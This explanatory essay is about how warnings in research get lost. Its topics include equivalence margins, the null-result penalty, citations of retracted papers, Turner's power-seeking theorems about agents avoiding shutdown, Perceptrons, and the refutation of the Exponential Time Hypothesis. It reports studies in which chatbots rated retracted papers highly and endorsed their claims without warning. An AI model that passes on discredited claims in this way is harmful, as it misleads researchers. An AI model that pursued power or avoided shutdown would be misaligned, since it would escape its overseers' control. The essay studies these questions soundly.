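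A nonsignificant result can come from a precise study of a tiny effect or from a study too small to detect any effect. Suppose two teams test whether a trained detector catches more false answers than a crude rule that flags long answers. Before they start, both decide that an improvement of less than 3 percentage points would not justify training the detector. This 3-point limit is their equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant.

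| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| False answers tested with each method | 300 | 7,500 |
| Caught by the crude rule | 150 (50%) | 3,750 (50%) |
| Caught by the detector | 153 (51%) | 3,825 (51%) |
| Difference | 1 point | 1 point |
| Standard error | 4.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −7.0 to 9.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 |

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If each method gets its own sample of *n* false answers, and the methods catch shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them, the standard error of the difference between the shares is √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The large study has 25 times as much data, so its interval is one fifth as wide.

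Both teams found the same improvement, and neither result is significant. But the small study's result is consistent with a detector anywhere from 7 points worse than the rule to 9 points better, which is three times the margin, so that team can fairly report only that its study was inconclusive. The large study's whole interval lies between −3 and 3, so that team can say any improvement is probably too small to be worth having.

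Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, make the same distinction about their own data, and support their claims that an effect is absent with two one-sided tests. In the detector example, one test checks whether the data rule out a difference of −3 points or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out 3 points or higher. For each test, the team divides the distance between the estimate and the margin by the standard error. Both results must exceed about 1.64 at the usual 5% level. The large study passes with 4.9 and 2.4, while the small one fails with 1.0 and 0.5.

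A warning usually needs only the test against the upper margin, because the author just has to rule out an improvement big enough to matter. The possibility that the detector is much worse than the crude rule is hardly a reason to work on it.

The teams have to choose the margin in advance, because someone who has already seen that the interval ends at 2.6 can pick 3 to rule out a worthwhile improvement or 2 to leave the question open. They should also explain the choice, because other laboratories may need a different margin. A laboratory that can train detectors almost for free might care about an improvement of 1 point, in which case even the large study is inconclusive.

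In the breast cancer abstract, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the new treatment might have slowed progression by about a quarter or sped it up by 14%. The wording with spin, "at least as effective", claimed too much. But a reader could easily take the wording without spin, "was not more effective", as proof that the treatment had no advantage. The trial didn't show that either, though this overstatement is milder. It would be more accurate to say that the trial did not show an advantage but could not rule out a considerable one.

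Researchers often make the mistake of claiming that two things are equivalent because the difference between them was not significant. In the studies of dental trials that *Spin in dental publications* reviewed, this was the most common kind of spin in the conclusions of abstracts. When there is too little data, the mistake promotes a treatment if a dentist says that a new filling is as good as the standard one. In alignment research, it may instead deter people from useful work, because saying that a new detector is only as good as a crude rule dismisses the detector.

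### Why authors soften bad news

Authors have good reason to expect that a null result will count against them. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) invited 14,087 researchers at leading economics institutions to take a survey, and 480 completed it. Each read short descriptions of four studies, loosely based on real papers. The main result of each study was randomly set to be either a sizeable, significant effect or an effect close to zero. The sample size and standard error were the same in both versions.

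The economists thought studies with null results were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published than the others, a relative drop of about a quarter. They also thought these studies were of lower quality and less important. Journal editors penalised null results about as much as PhD students did, so inexperience doesn't explain the penalty.

One of the descriptions shows how uncertain a null result can be. Researchers gave $8,000 to randomly chosen students from low-income homes to see whether more would finish a degree. In the null version, the share who finished rose by 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 2.9, which gives a 95% interval from about −4.6 to 6.8. In the successful version it rose by 6.6 points, an effect the null version did not rule out. The intervals were equally wide, so an economist who marked studies down for being this imprecise would have reason to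 mark down both.

In a second experiment, 95 PhD students and early-career researchers rated null results as much less precisely estimated than significant ones, although the precision was identical. At least part of the penalty therefore looks like a mistake in statistical reasoning.

When the description included a forecast by experts that the effect would be large, a null result lowered the perceived chance of publication by a further 6.3 points. This is discouraging, because a null result is especially useful as a warning when many people expect the idea to work.

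The way authors report uncertainty may also matter. The penalty on the chance of publication was 3.7 points larger when the description gave a p-value instead of a standard error, but the 95% interval for this difference ran from −0.6 to 7.9, so the finding is inconclusive on its own. The evidence is stronger for perceived quality, where p-values increased the penalty by about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings. Giving the estimate with its standard error or interval takes an author no extra work, and readers need that information anyway.

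The survey measured what economists believe about publication, not how authors write, and very few of those invited replied. Still, someone who expects to lose a quarter of her chance of publication has a motive to open with the subgroup that improved. Alignment researchers who post on forums don't need an editor's approval, but they want jobs, grants and readers, so they probably feel a similar pressure.

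Language models could make reports of null results even rarer. Bao and colleagues asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for problems taken from real papers. The human authors had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model made such predictions far less often. In a separate analysis of 39 million papers, a smaller share stated anywhere that an effect or difference was absent after ChatGPT's release than before it. The timing does not prove that language models caused the change.

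### Registered reports, workshops and a new journal

Chopra and colleagues recommend that journals decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. In the best-known form of this, the registered report, researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and if the journal accepts it, the editors commit to publishing the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then have much less to gain from spin.

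Registered reports seem to bring more negative results into print. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt. The study also didn't measure whether readers understand a negative result better when it comes from a registered report.

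When a trial's plan is on record, readers can check whether the authors later changed the main outcome, and software can help. Ajdovec and colleagues had three small language models vote on whether a reported outcome matched the planned one. The vote was right about 90% of the time on 2,496 pairs. A program that always answered "different" would have been right about 79% of the time, so the gain was modest, but the models were small and old by current standards.

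Registered reports are a poor fit for much alignment research. Jess Riedel, a managing editor of a new alignment journal, acknowledged the problem of selective reporting but thought a journal could only solve it by requiring authors to register experiments in advance. Authors who disliked the rule could publish elsewhere, so journals would have to act together. Riedel also thought this would be very cumbersome for exploratory work, where researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have started. This objection is weaker for an expensive final test of a method, when the team already knows what would count as success.

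Machine learning researchers have also set up workshops for negative results. One series, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", began in 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. For a 2025 workshop, the organisers asked authors to describe a practical problem, a published method that should have solved it, what happened instead, and why. The explanation of why is the most useful part for someone deciding whether to try again. But a workshop paper usually counts for less in a career than a full publication, so these workshops only partly reduce the career disadvantage of a null result.

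When Riedel's Alignment Journal announced its scope in September 2026, it said of negative results that "we would like more of them". It listed impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to make an idea mathematically precise that failed "for an articulable reason". The more serious a caveat is, the more prominently authors have to state it, if necessary in the abstract, where Boutron and her colleagues found the most spin.

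According to the Alignment Journal's published plans, its editors will also publish a second abstract, written by a reviewer, with each accepted paper. It will cover the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, and which readers would find the paper worth their time. Authors can dispute the wording, but if they lose, they must accept the text or withdraw the paper. The organisers tried this with the proceedings of a 2025 conference and saw very little conflict between authors and reviewers, but they did not test whether readers understood the papers better. The idea is still promising for negative results, because a reviewer has less reason than the author to make a failure sound encouraging.

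Many failed projects will still have no place in the journal. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, and they decline training techniques that lack a principled basis and are judged mainly by performance. A proof that no detector of a certain kind can work would qualify. The researcher whose small-model detector failed would probably have to publish her result on a forum and write the abstract herself.

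## Warnings added after publication

An author can warn readers about a problem in her abstract only if she knows about it when she writes. Suppose the researcher with the small-model detector had first reported that it worked, then discovered six months later that it had only learned to flag long answers. By then, people would have read her post, cited it or built on it. She could edit the post or publish a correction, but neither would automatically reach people who had already read the original.

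Journals have the same problem when they retract a paper, or withdraw it after publication because of serious errors, misconduct or a breach of the rules. A retraction is about as strong as a warning can be, so if later authors miss it, they will probably miss milder warnings too.

### Citations of retracted papers

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research. Among sentences citing these papers in open-access articles, they found 13,252 published after the calendar year of the retraction, by which time most citing authors could have heard about it. Only 722 of those (5.4%) came from articles that acknowledged the retraction.

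The true share may be a little higher. Hsiao and Schneider searched for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn" near the citation, or for a citation of the retraction notice, then checked the matches by hand, so they would have missed an author who wrote only that the results were fabricated. An author who doesn't mention a retraction may also know about it and think the cited detail is sound. But citations appeared in much the same parts of articles before and after retraction, which suggests that most authors kept using the papers as they always had.

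Hsiao and Schneider also summarise a case study of a 2005 clinical trial of omega-3 fatty acids, which the journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Of 112 later citations, five mentioned the retraction. The investigators then examined 161 citations of 35 of the later articles that described the trial's methods or results. In 23 of the 161, the authors relied on information from the retracted trial without citing it, so even a reader who checked every listed source would not have come across the retraction notice.

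Notoriety seems to help readers notice a retraction. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism was partially retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. Authors who cited it acknowledged the retraction in 38% of 322 citations between 2005 and 2010, and in 72% of 502 between 2011 and 2018. Part of the reason must be that many people cite Wakefield's paper to discuss the scandal, while nobody cites an obscure fish oil trial for that purpose.

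It is less clear whether retractions reduce citations. One earlier study found that 240 of 250 retracted papers received fewer citations after retraction than in an equally long period before it. However, most papers are cited less as they age, so measuring the effect of retraction requires a comparison group. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports on a study that compared clinical trials with and without retractions or milder editorial notices. Citations rose and fell similarly in both groups, and the researchers saw "little evidence" that either type of notice made any meaningful difference.

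Some readers never see a retraction notice because, as Schneider told the Illinois News Bureau, a paper may be on several websites, not all of which show that it is retracted. She added that about 10% of retraction notices give no reason. A reader of such a notice can't tell whether the finding is wrong or the authors only broke a rule, for instance by publishing the same paper twice.

### How a contested claim became accepted

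Evidence against a claim can fail to spread even when it appears early. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid and are damaged by it. β amyloid is the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations those papers used to support their statements about it.

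Ten of the papers contained the most important experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, out of the thousands in a typical sample. Over the next 12 years, the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Nobody published a rebuttal of the data in the six critical papers.

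Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, and found that 95% of them passed through four reviews by the same research group. None of the reviews contained new data. A researcher who learned the subject from them would have followed their references to the supportive experiments and had little reason to suspect that other experiments existed.

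Some authors cited the critical work but changed its meaning. One laboratory had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim. Other authors presented guesses as facts. The original researchers had written that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later paper cited them when stating that the deposits come before other damage.

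The distorted claim also became a reason to pursue and fund a research direction. Greenberg obtained nine funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and found 23 citations to the experimental data in them. Twenty were to supportive papers, two misdescribed a critical paper as supportive, and one accurately cited critical findings.

Greenberg chose one claim because it was widely accepted and important to patients, so his study can't show how often this happens. He also did not test whether the claim was true. He suggests, plausibly, that negative results spread poorly because a laboratory that doesn't find a protein has little to write about after its first paper, whereas one that finds it can write ten papers about what it does. The vaccine experiments showed that people may go on relying on a claim after seeing a correction, but many authors in Greenberg's network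 had probably never seen the critical data.

### Chatbots and retracted papers

Researchers increasingly learn about papers from language models, which could in principle attach a warning to every mention of a retracted one. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested this in September 2024 with 4o-mini, a small version of ChatGPT. They chose 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online and that a journal had retracted or somebody had seriously questioned. They gave the model each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to assess the quality of the research. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model gave 73% of the articles an average score of at least three out of four.

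They also extracted 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. The model always endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. Its answers were more cautious on some well-known health controversies, such as ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19. A positive answer was not always wrong, because other studies may support a claim from a retracted paper.

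A model asked to assess an article's quality might have information about a retraction and not mention it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore asked three downloadable models directly whether articles had been retracted. The models had no web access and were given the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B did best, identifying 18% as retracted, and a version of DeepSeek R1 did worst, identifying 12%. For 125 of the articles, all three models answered that there had been no retraction. Even when the models correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

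Both studies accidentally tested a warning placed inside the text. In the first, two of the abstracts were retraction notices, and the model gave those articles average grades of 1.01 and 1.13. In the second, three articles in a comparison set still had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. These samples are tiny, but the contrast with 12% to 18% is large.

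The models seldom made the opposite mistake of wrongly reporting a retraction. With titles and abstracts from the comparison set, they did so 28 times and gave more than 48,000 correct answers. They were much less discriminating when Thelwall asked whether articles contained clear errors of method. Depending on the model and the journal, they reported such errors in 58% to nearly 100% of the articles that received a clear answer. A warning that applies to almost every paper would not help someone choose what to build on.

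In 2025, web search had not solved the problem, though it should help. For each of 15 retracted articles, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the retracted article, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers right for eight articles. Three tools made for scientific research did not get all five right for any article.

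In the overviews and lists, the tools presented between two and eight of the 15 retracted articles without a warning. A low figure is not necessarily a good sign, because a tool may leave out a retracted article only because it failed to find it. Newer models have since replaced those in all three studies, and a current one that searches the web may do much better, but it can pass on a notice only if it runs the search and reaches a page that shows one.

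### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A retraction usually means that something was wrong with the paper, but the alignment researcher Alex Turner came to think that some of his correct theorems were misleading people.

Many researchers worry that advanced AI systems will try to gain power whatever their final goals, since power is useful for almost anything. The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones is called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Turner and his colleagues, gave a mathematical version of part of this idea.

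The paper studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each state it visits. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. For example, an agent might have to either shut down for good or enter a room with three spots, where it can stay put or move to another spot but can't leave. The four places (shutdown and the three spots) have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order.

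There are 24 possible orders. An agent that cares enough about the long run will always head for the place worth 4, which is shutdown in 6 of the orders and a spot in the room in the other 18. So the optimal policy avoids shutdown for three-quarters of these reward functions, even though none of them includes a term for survival.

Turner and his colleagues defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

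Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front turns a total over time into something like a reward per step. In the example, if all 24 orders are equally likely, the formula gives the average value of the best place the agent can settle, which is 2.5 for shutdown and 3.75 for the room.

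Turner and his colleagues proved a general result about any two choices where the options after one include a copy of the options after the other. A copy is a set that matches the original once you swap the labels on some states. The choice with more options tends to give more power. It also tends to be optimal, as long as the agent can't reach the same states by some third route. "Tends" means that if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

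None of this establishes what a trained AI system will do. Training rarely produces an optimal policy, and real tasks often hide part of the situation from the agent. Both limits appear in the paper's conclusion, along with a statement that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. Developers also don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Power in this sense is only the ability to get what one wants, and Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent could want it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

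### Turner's second thoughts

Turner later concluded that the paper "super strongly" made a mistake about reward. Developers use reward during training to make some behaviour more likely, but the trained system need not pursue reward or have an optimal policy. Turner now considers the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) similarly distinguishes what developers reward from what a system learns to pursue.

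Turner added disclaimers about this to the 2021 paper and judged the updated version "at least passable in this regard". He has written that he still likes the paper, is proud of it and thinks it was well written within its scope.

By then he had also written a sequel, which the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2022. In it he replaced optimality with a weaker condition, that changing a decision-maker's goal can redirect it toward different outcomes. The new theorems cover agents that pick the best of a few random plans or settle for any plan that is good enough. When Turner announced the sequel, he wrote that whenever he had imagined posting it, he felt sharing the result would "just make it worse". By "it" he meant common worries about AI systems maximising some fixed quantity, which he had come to see as subtly misguided.

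He raised this concern without arguing for it. In the same announcement, he called the theory beautiful and recommended the sequel over the first paper for explaining the risk of power-seeking to other machine learning researchers. He still thought the theorems were informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences. A newcomer would learn from the announcement that he loved the work and that something about it bothered him, but would have to look elsewhere to find out what. Nobody has measured whether the announcement drew people toward the approach or away from it.

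In a separate complaint, one critic argued in a long forum discussion that readers could not tell what the theorems proved without absorbing about 20 formal definitions, each building on earlier ones. He wanted a simple description of the environments where the main claim applied. As a counterexample, he described a car on a one-way street. Staying put keeps more of the street available, yet for most reward functions the optimal policy is to drive on. Turner replied that the street violates one of the theorem's conditions, because the states ahead are among those the waiting car can still reach. He agreed that the paper needed to explain this condition better.

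The critic also thought the paper's title could suggest that it proved a central argument for AI risk. Turner answered that such advice had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He had since qualified his claims more carefully than he had seen in most other work, and wrote that "at some point, you're hedging too much." This is a fair reply to someone who always wants one more caveat, and the introduction did state that the results don't apply to learned policies.

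But part of the exchange supports the critic. Turner had asked whether the critic had read the paper's limitations section. The critic knew the theorems well enough to construct counterexamples, but he could not find such a section. Turner apologised and said he had meant the part of the discussion about future work. If such a determined reader can miss a caution there, most other readers will miss it too.

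### The version people still discuss

In 2024 the philosopher Thorstad criticised two sets of power-seeking theorems, including Turner's from 2021. In 2026 he concentrated on the 2021 theorems because most later ones, including the sequel, had built on them. That choice makes sense for examining the foundations, but people who first meet the subject through Thorstad will learn mainly about the version whose framing Turner considers misleading. His choice is only limited evidence of what other people read.

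Thorstad's objections go beyond Turner's disclaimers. He argues that the case for catastrophe requires agents that would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that a tendency to keep options open falls far short of that. He also doubts that counting shuffled rewards reveals much about any actual agent, since an actual agent acts on the rewards it has.

Thorstad's most inventive objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If ten such states replace shutdown in the earlier example, and all 13 places have different rewards, the best place for a patient agent is in Dreamland in 10 out of every 13 arrangements of those rewards. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there. Thorstad has sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would see the ten states as much the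 same, but anyone who makes it has given up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

These objections would still apply if everybody read the updated paper, because Turner's disclaimers changed the interpretation but not the theorems. A reader who wants a complete account therefore needs to read several documents.

### Where each warning sat

| Warning | Location | Who could easily miss it |
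|---|---|---|
| Retraction | The journal's page and some databases | People with a saved copy, or who knew the paper only through other articles |
| Data against the amyloid claim | Separate research papers | People who learned the subject from reviews |
| Cautions in Turner's 2021 paper | Introduction, discussion and conclusion | People who knew only the title |
| Turner's later disclaimers | The updated paper | People who had read an earlier version |
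| Turner's doubts about the sequel | His announcement of it | People who found the sequel by itself |
| Thorstad's objections | Separate philosophy papers | Machine learning researchers who don't follow philosophy |

Only the cautions and disclaimers in Turner's 2021 paper appeared in the same document as the claim they qualified. The accidental results with chatbots suggest that this placement matters a great deal, and that the title is a good place for a serious warning because it stays with every copy of the paper. None of these studies tested this on researchers, but it is reasonable to guess that they would also notice "RETRACTED" in a title more often than a notice on another website.

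A new title won't warn people who have already read the work, so the author has to contact them. After reading an early version of Turner's paper, one influential critic of AI safety seems to have believed that it formalised the whole instrumental convergence thesis. Turner talked to him about the newer results and their limitations. Contacting readers individually is slow, but most authors would have few people to contact. Half of the retracted papers in Hsiao and Schneider's data had at most one citation before the year of retraction, and three-quarters had at most ten. In an afternoon, an author could write to everyone who had cited a typical paper.

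For well-known work, correcting the few documents most people learn from would be more efficient. Greenberg simulated something like this by rebuilding his citation network as if every author who supported the amyloid claim had also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became as central as the supportive ones. In the real network, nearly all citation paths ran through four review articles, so adding a paragraph about the critical data to each might have achieved much of the same effect.

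## Perceptrons and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Turner's theorems are only a few years old, so their effect on the field is hard to judge. Two older negative claims from mathematics have better-known histories. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what a simple kind of neural network cannot compute. Many people blame it for stopping neural network research for more than a decade. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. Computer scientists had used it to warn each other off hundreds of searches for faster algorithms.

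### What a perceptron cannot compute

In its simplest form, a perceptron takes inputs that are 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it in the late 1950s, along with a rule for learning the weights from examples. The rule always finds weights that work if such weights exist.

For some simple tasks they don't. Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A perceptron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold θ would have to meet four conditions:

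| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > θ |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > θ |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. By the first condition, θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find weights and a threshold that meet all four.

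A second layer removes the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another that both are, and a third can fire when the first does and the second doesn't. Researchers knew this long before 1969, but they lacked a good way to learn the weights of the middle units.

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of a more general theorem in the book. Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons that classify a picture of *n* black or white pixels by weighing the outputs of detectors, each of which receives input from at most *k* pixels. They asked how large *k* has to be for a given task. A perceptron can determine whether the number of black pixels is odd only if at least one detector receives input from all *n* pixels.

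The proof uses an average over all rearrangements of the pixels. Rearranging them doesn't change how many are black, so if a weighted sum gives the right answer for every picture, its average does too. That average depends only on the number of black pixels, *m*, and is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. As *m* goes from 0 to *n*, the right answer changes *n* times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree at most *k* can cross it at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

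Minsky and Papert also proved that for any fixed *k*, once the picture is large enough, no number of detectors is enough to tell whether a figure is in one piece. These theorems are still true. They apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights on top of detectors that each see a limited part of the picture.

### The guess about more layers

Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert discussed extending perceptrons to networks with several layers, about which they had proved very little. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile." They added that somebody might discover "some powerful convergence theorem" for such machines.

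That remark is close to a reopening condition, a stated fact or discovery that would make a dead end worth trying again, but it described the discovery too narrowly. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. They trained small networks on exclusive-or and on the odd-or-even task, and concluded that Minsky and Papert's "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced". Backpropagation has no general guarantee of finding the right weights, so a reader waiting for a convergence theorem would have missed it.

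In an expanded edition in 1988, Minsky and Papert objected that the new experiments were small and that success on small problems might not carry over to large ones. This was a fair point about the evidence at the time, but the guess was badly wrong, since today's leading AI systems are networks with many layers.

### Did the book stop the research?

In the usual story, readers took the exclusive-or result as evidence against neural networks in general, funders lost interest, and hardly anyone returned to the subject until the 1980s. If that is right, the result deterred far more research than it should have.

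Minsky and Papert did want to discourage people. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert recalled that they were motivated partly because "funding and research energy were being dissipated" on misleading attempts to use neural networks in practice. But they denied having interrupted a promising line of work. According to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, "progress had already come to a virtual halt" because the field lacked adequate theories.

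The authors had an obvious interest in this version of events, but the sociologist Mikel Olazaran supports some of it in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He interviewed participants and found that Rosenblatt and other network builders already knew about the limits of single-layer machines and had tried and failed to train deeper ones. Before the book came out, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had also turned to adaptive filters for processing signals, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to a robot controlled by symbolic programs.

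Olazaran argues that network researchers read the theorems as showing the need for more layers, while supporters of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules, read them as showing that networks were finished. The second reading prevailed while symbolic AI was also gaining money and recruits. A few researchers still kept working on networks, including Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and Kunihiko Fukushima.

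As with the 1954 study of stomach bacteria, the field was already changing direction when *Perceptrons* was published. Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to the early decline, because they had published some of the book's results by 1967 and had been arguing their case in person. The field also lost its best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in 1971. The book probably made the decline deeper and longer, but nobody can say by how much.

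*Perceptrons* clearly presents its paragraph on multilayer networks as opinion, separate from its theorems. But because that paragraph follows a couple of hundred pages of proofs, readers are likely to give it some of the same authority, and "Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks can't work" is easier to repeat than the theorems and the guess stated separately.

### Warnings that depend on an assumption

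Computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem has no fast algorithm, but they can often prove that a fast algorithm for it would give one for another problem that people have failed to speed up for decades. This lets them warn researchers against looking for a fast algorithm for the first problem while stating the assumption behind the warning, which is that the second problem has none.

The most popular assumptions concerned satisfiability. In the version called 3-SAT, a formula has *n* true-or-false variables and a list of clauses with at most three parts each, such as "*a* is true or *b* is false or *c* is true". The question is whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ settings. The best method known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems.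 For 100 variables, that is roughly 400 billion steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for exhaustive search.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that such improvements have a limit, a fixed number *b* greater than 1 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about *b*ⁿ steps. The strong version (SETH) is the conjecture that, for clauses with up to *k* parts, the best possible base approaches 2 as *k* grows. If so, exhaustive search is nearly the best anyone can do for long clauses.

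Nobody had proved either. Around 2024, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing ETH and two similar hypotheses, and he later published the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, which he granted was "not mathematical evidence". He also had a hunch. ETH was therefore a guess, like the one about multilayer networks, but it had a name and a precise statement.

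### Edit distance

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. "Kitten" and "sitting" are three edits apart. For two strings of length *L*, the textbook algorithm fills in a table of *L*² cells, so strings ten times as long take a hundred times as much work. People wanted a faster algorithm for comparing long strings such as DNA sequences.

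In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that an exact algorithm taking *L*^1.9 steps, or *L* to any fixed power below 2, would refute SETH. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, sets out a version of the argument:

1. Split a formula's *n* variables into two halves, and list all of the roughly 2^(*n*/2) settings of each half.
2. For each setting, write a row of digits with one digit per clause: 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause, and 1 if it doesn't.
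3. Look for a row from each list such that no clause has a 1 in both. The two settings together then satisfy the whole formula. This is called the orthogonal vectors problem.
4. Encode the two lists as two long strings whose edit distance reveals whether such a pair exists.

The strings are about 2^(*n*/2) long. The textbook algorithm therefore takes about 2ⁿ steps, the same as exhaustive search, while an *L*^1.9 algorithm would take about 1.93ⁿ. Under SETH, that running time is impossible once the clauses are long enough.

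Backurs and Indyk's theorem gave algorithm designers reason to stop looking for an exact *L*^1.9 method unless they were prepared to refute SETH in the process. Zhou notes that this kind of result does not exclude an algorithm that only divides *L*² by a power of log *L*. The theorem also applies to exact answers on the hardest inputs, so it was not a reason to give up on estimates. In 2020, Alexandr Andoni and Negev Shekel Nosatzki found a way to estimate edit distance to within a constant factor in close to linear time.

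Some journalists dropped the condition. Lance Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) discussed a complaint that the press had presented the result as showing that nobody could improve on the standard method. Fortnow wrote that "we can't be completely confident" in assumptions as strong as SETH, though he didn't expect anyone to disprove them soon.

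### What the refutation changed

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that solves satisfiability for clauses of any fixed length *k* faster than ETH allows. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in its running time is roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. This refutes ETH, and therefore also SETH, which implies ETH. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), found by an internal Claude model.

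This did not produce a faster algorithm for edit distance. Backurs and Indyk had proved that a fast algorithm for edit distance would give a fast one for satisfiability, but the converse doesn't follow. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, makes the same point about orthogonal vectors, the problem in the third step above. SETH no longer supports the conjecture that this problem can't be solved much faster, but nobody has refuted the conjecture.

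The refutation doesn't help solve satisfiability in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

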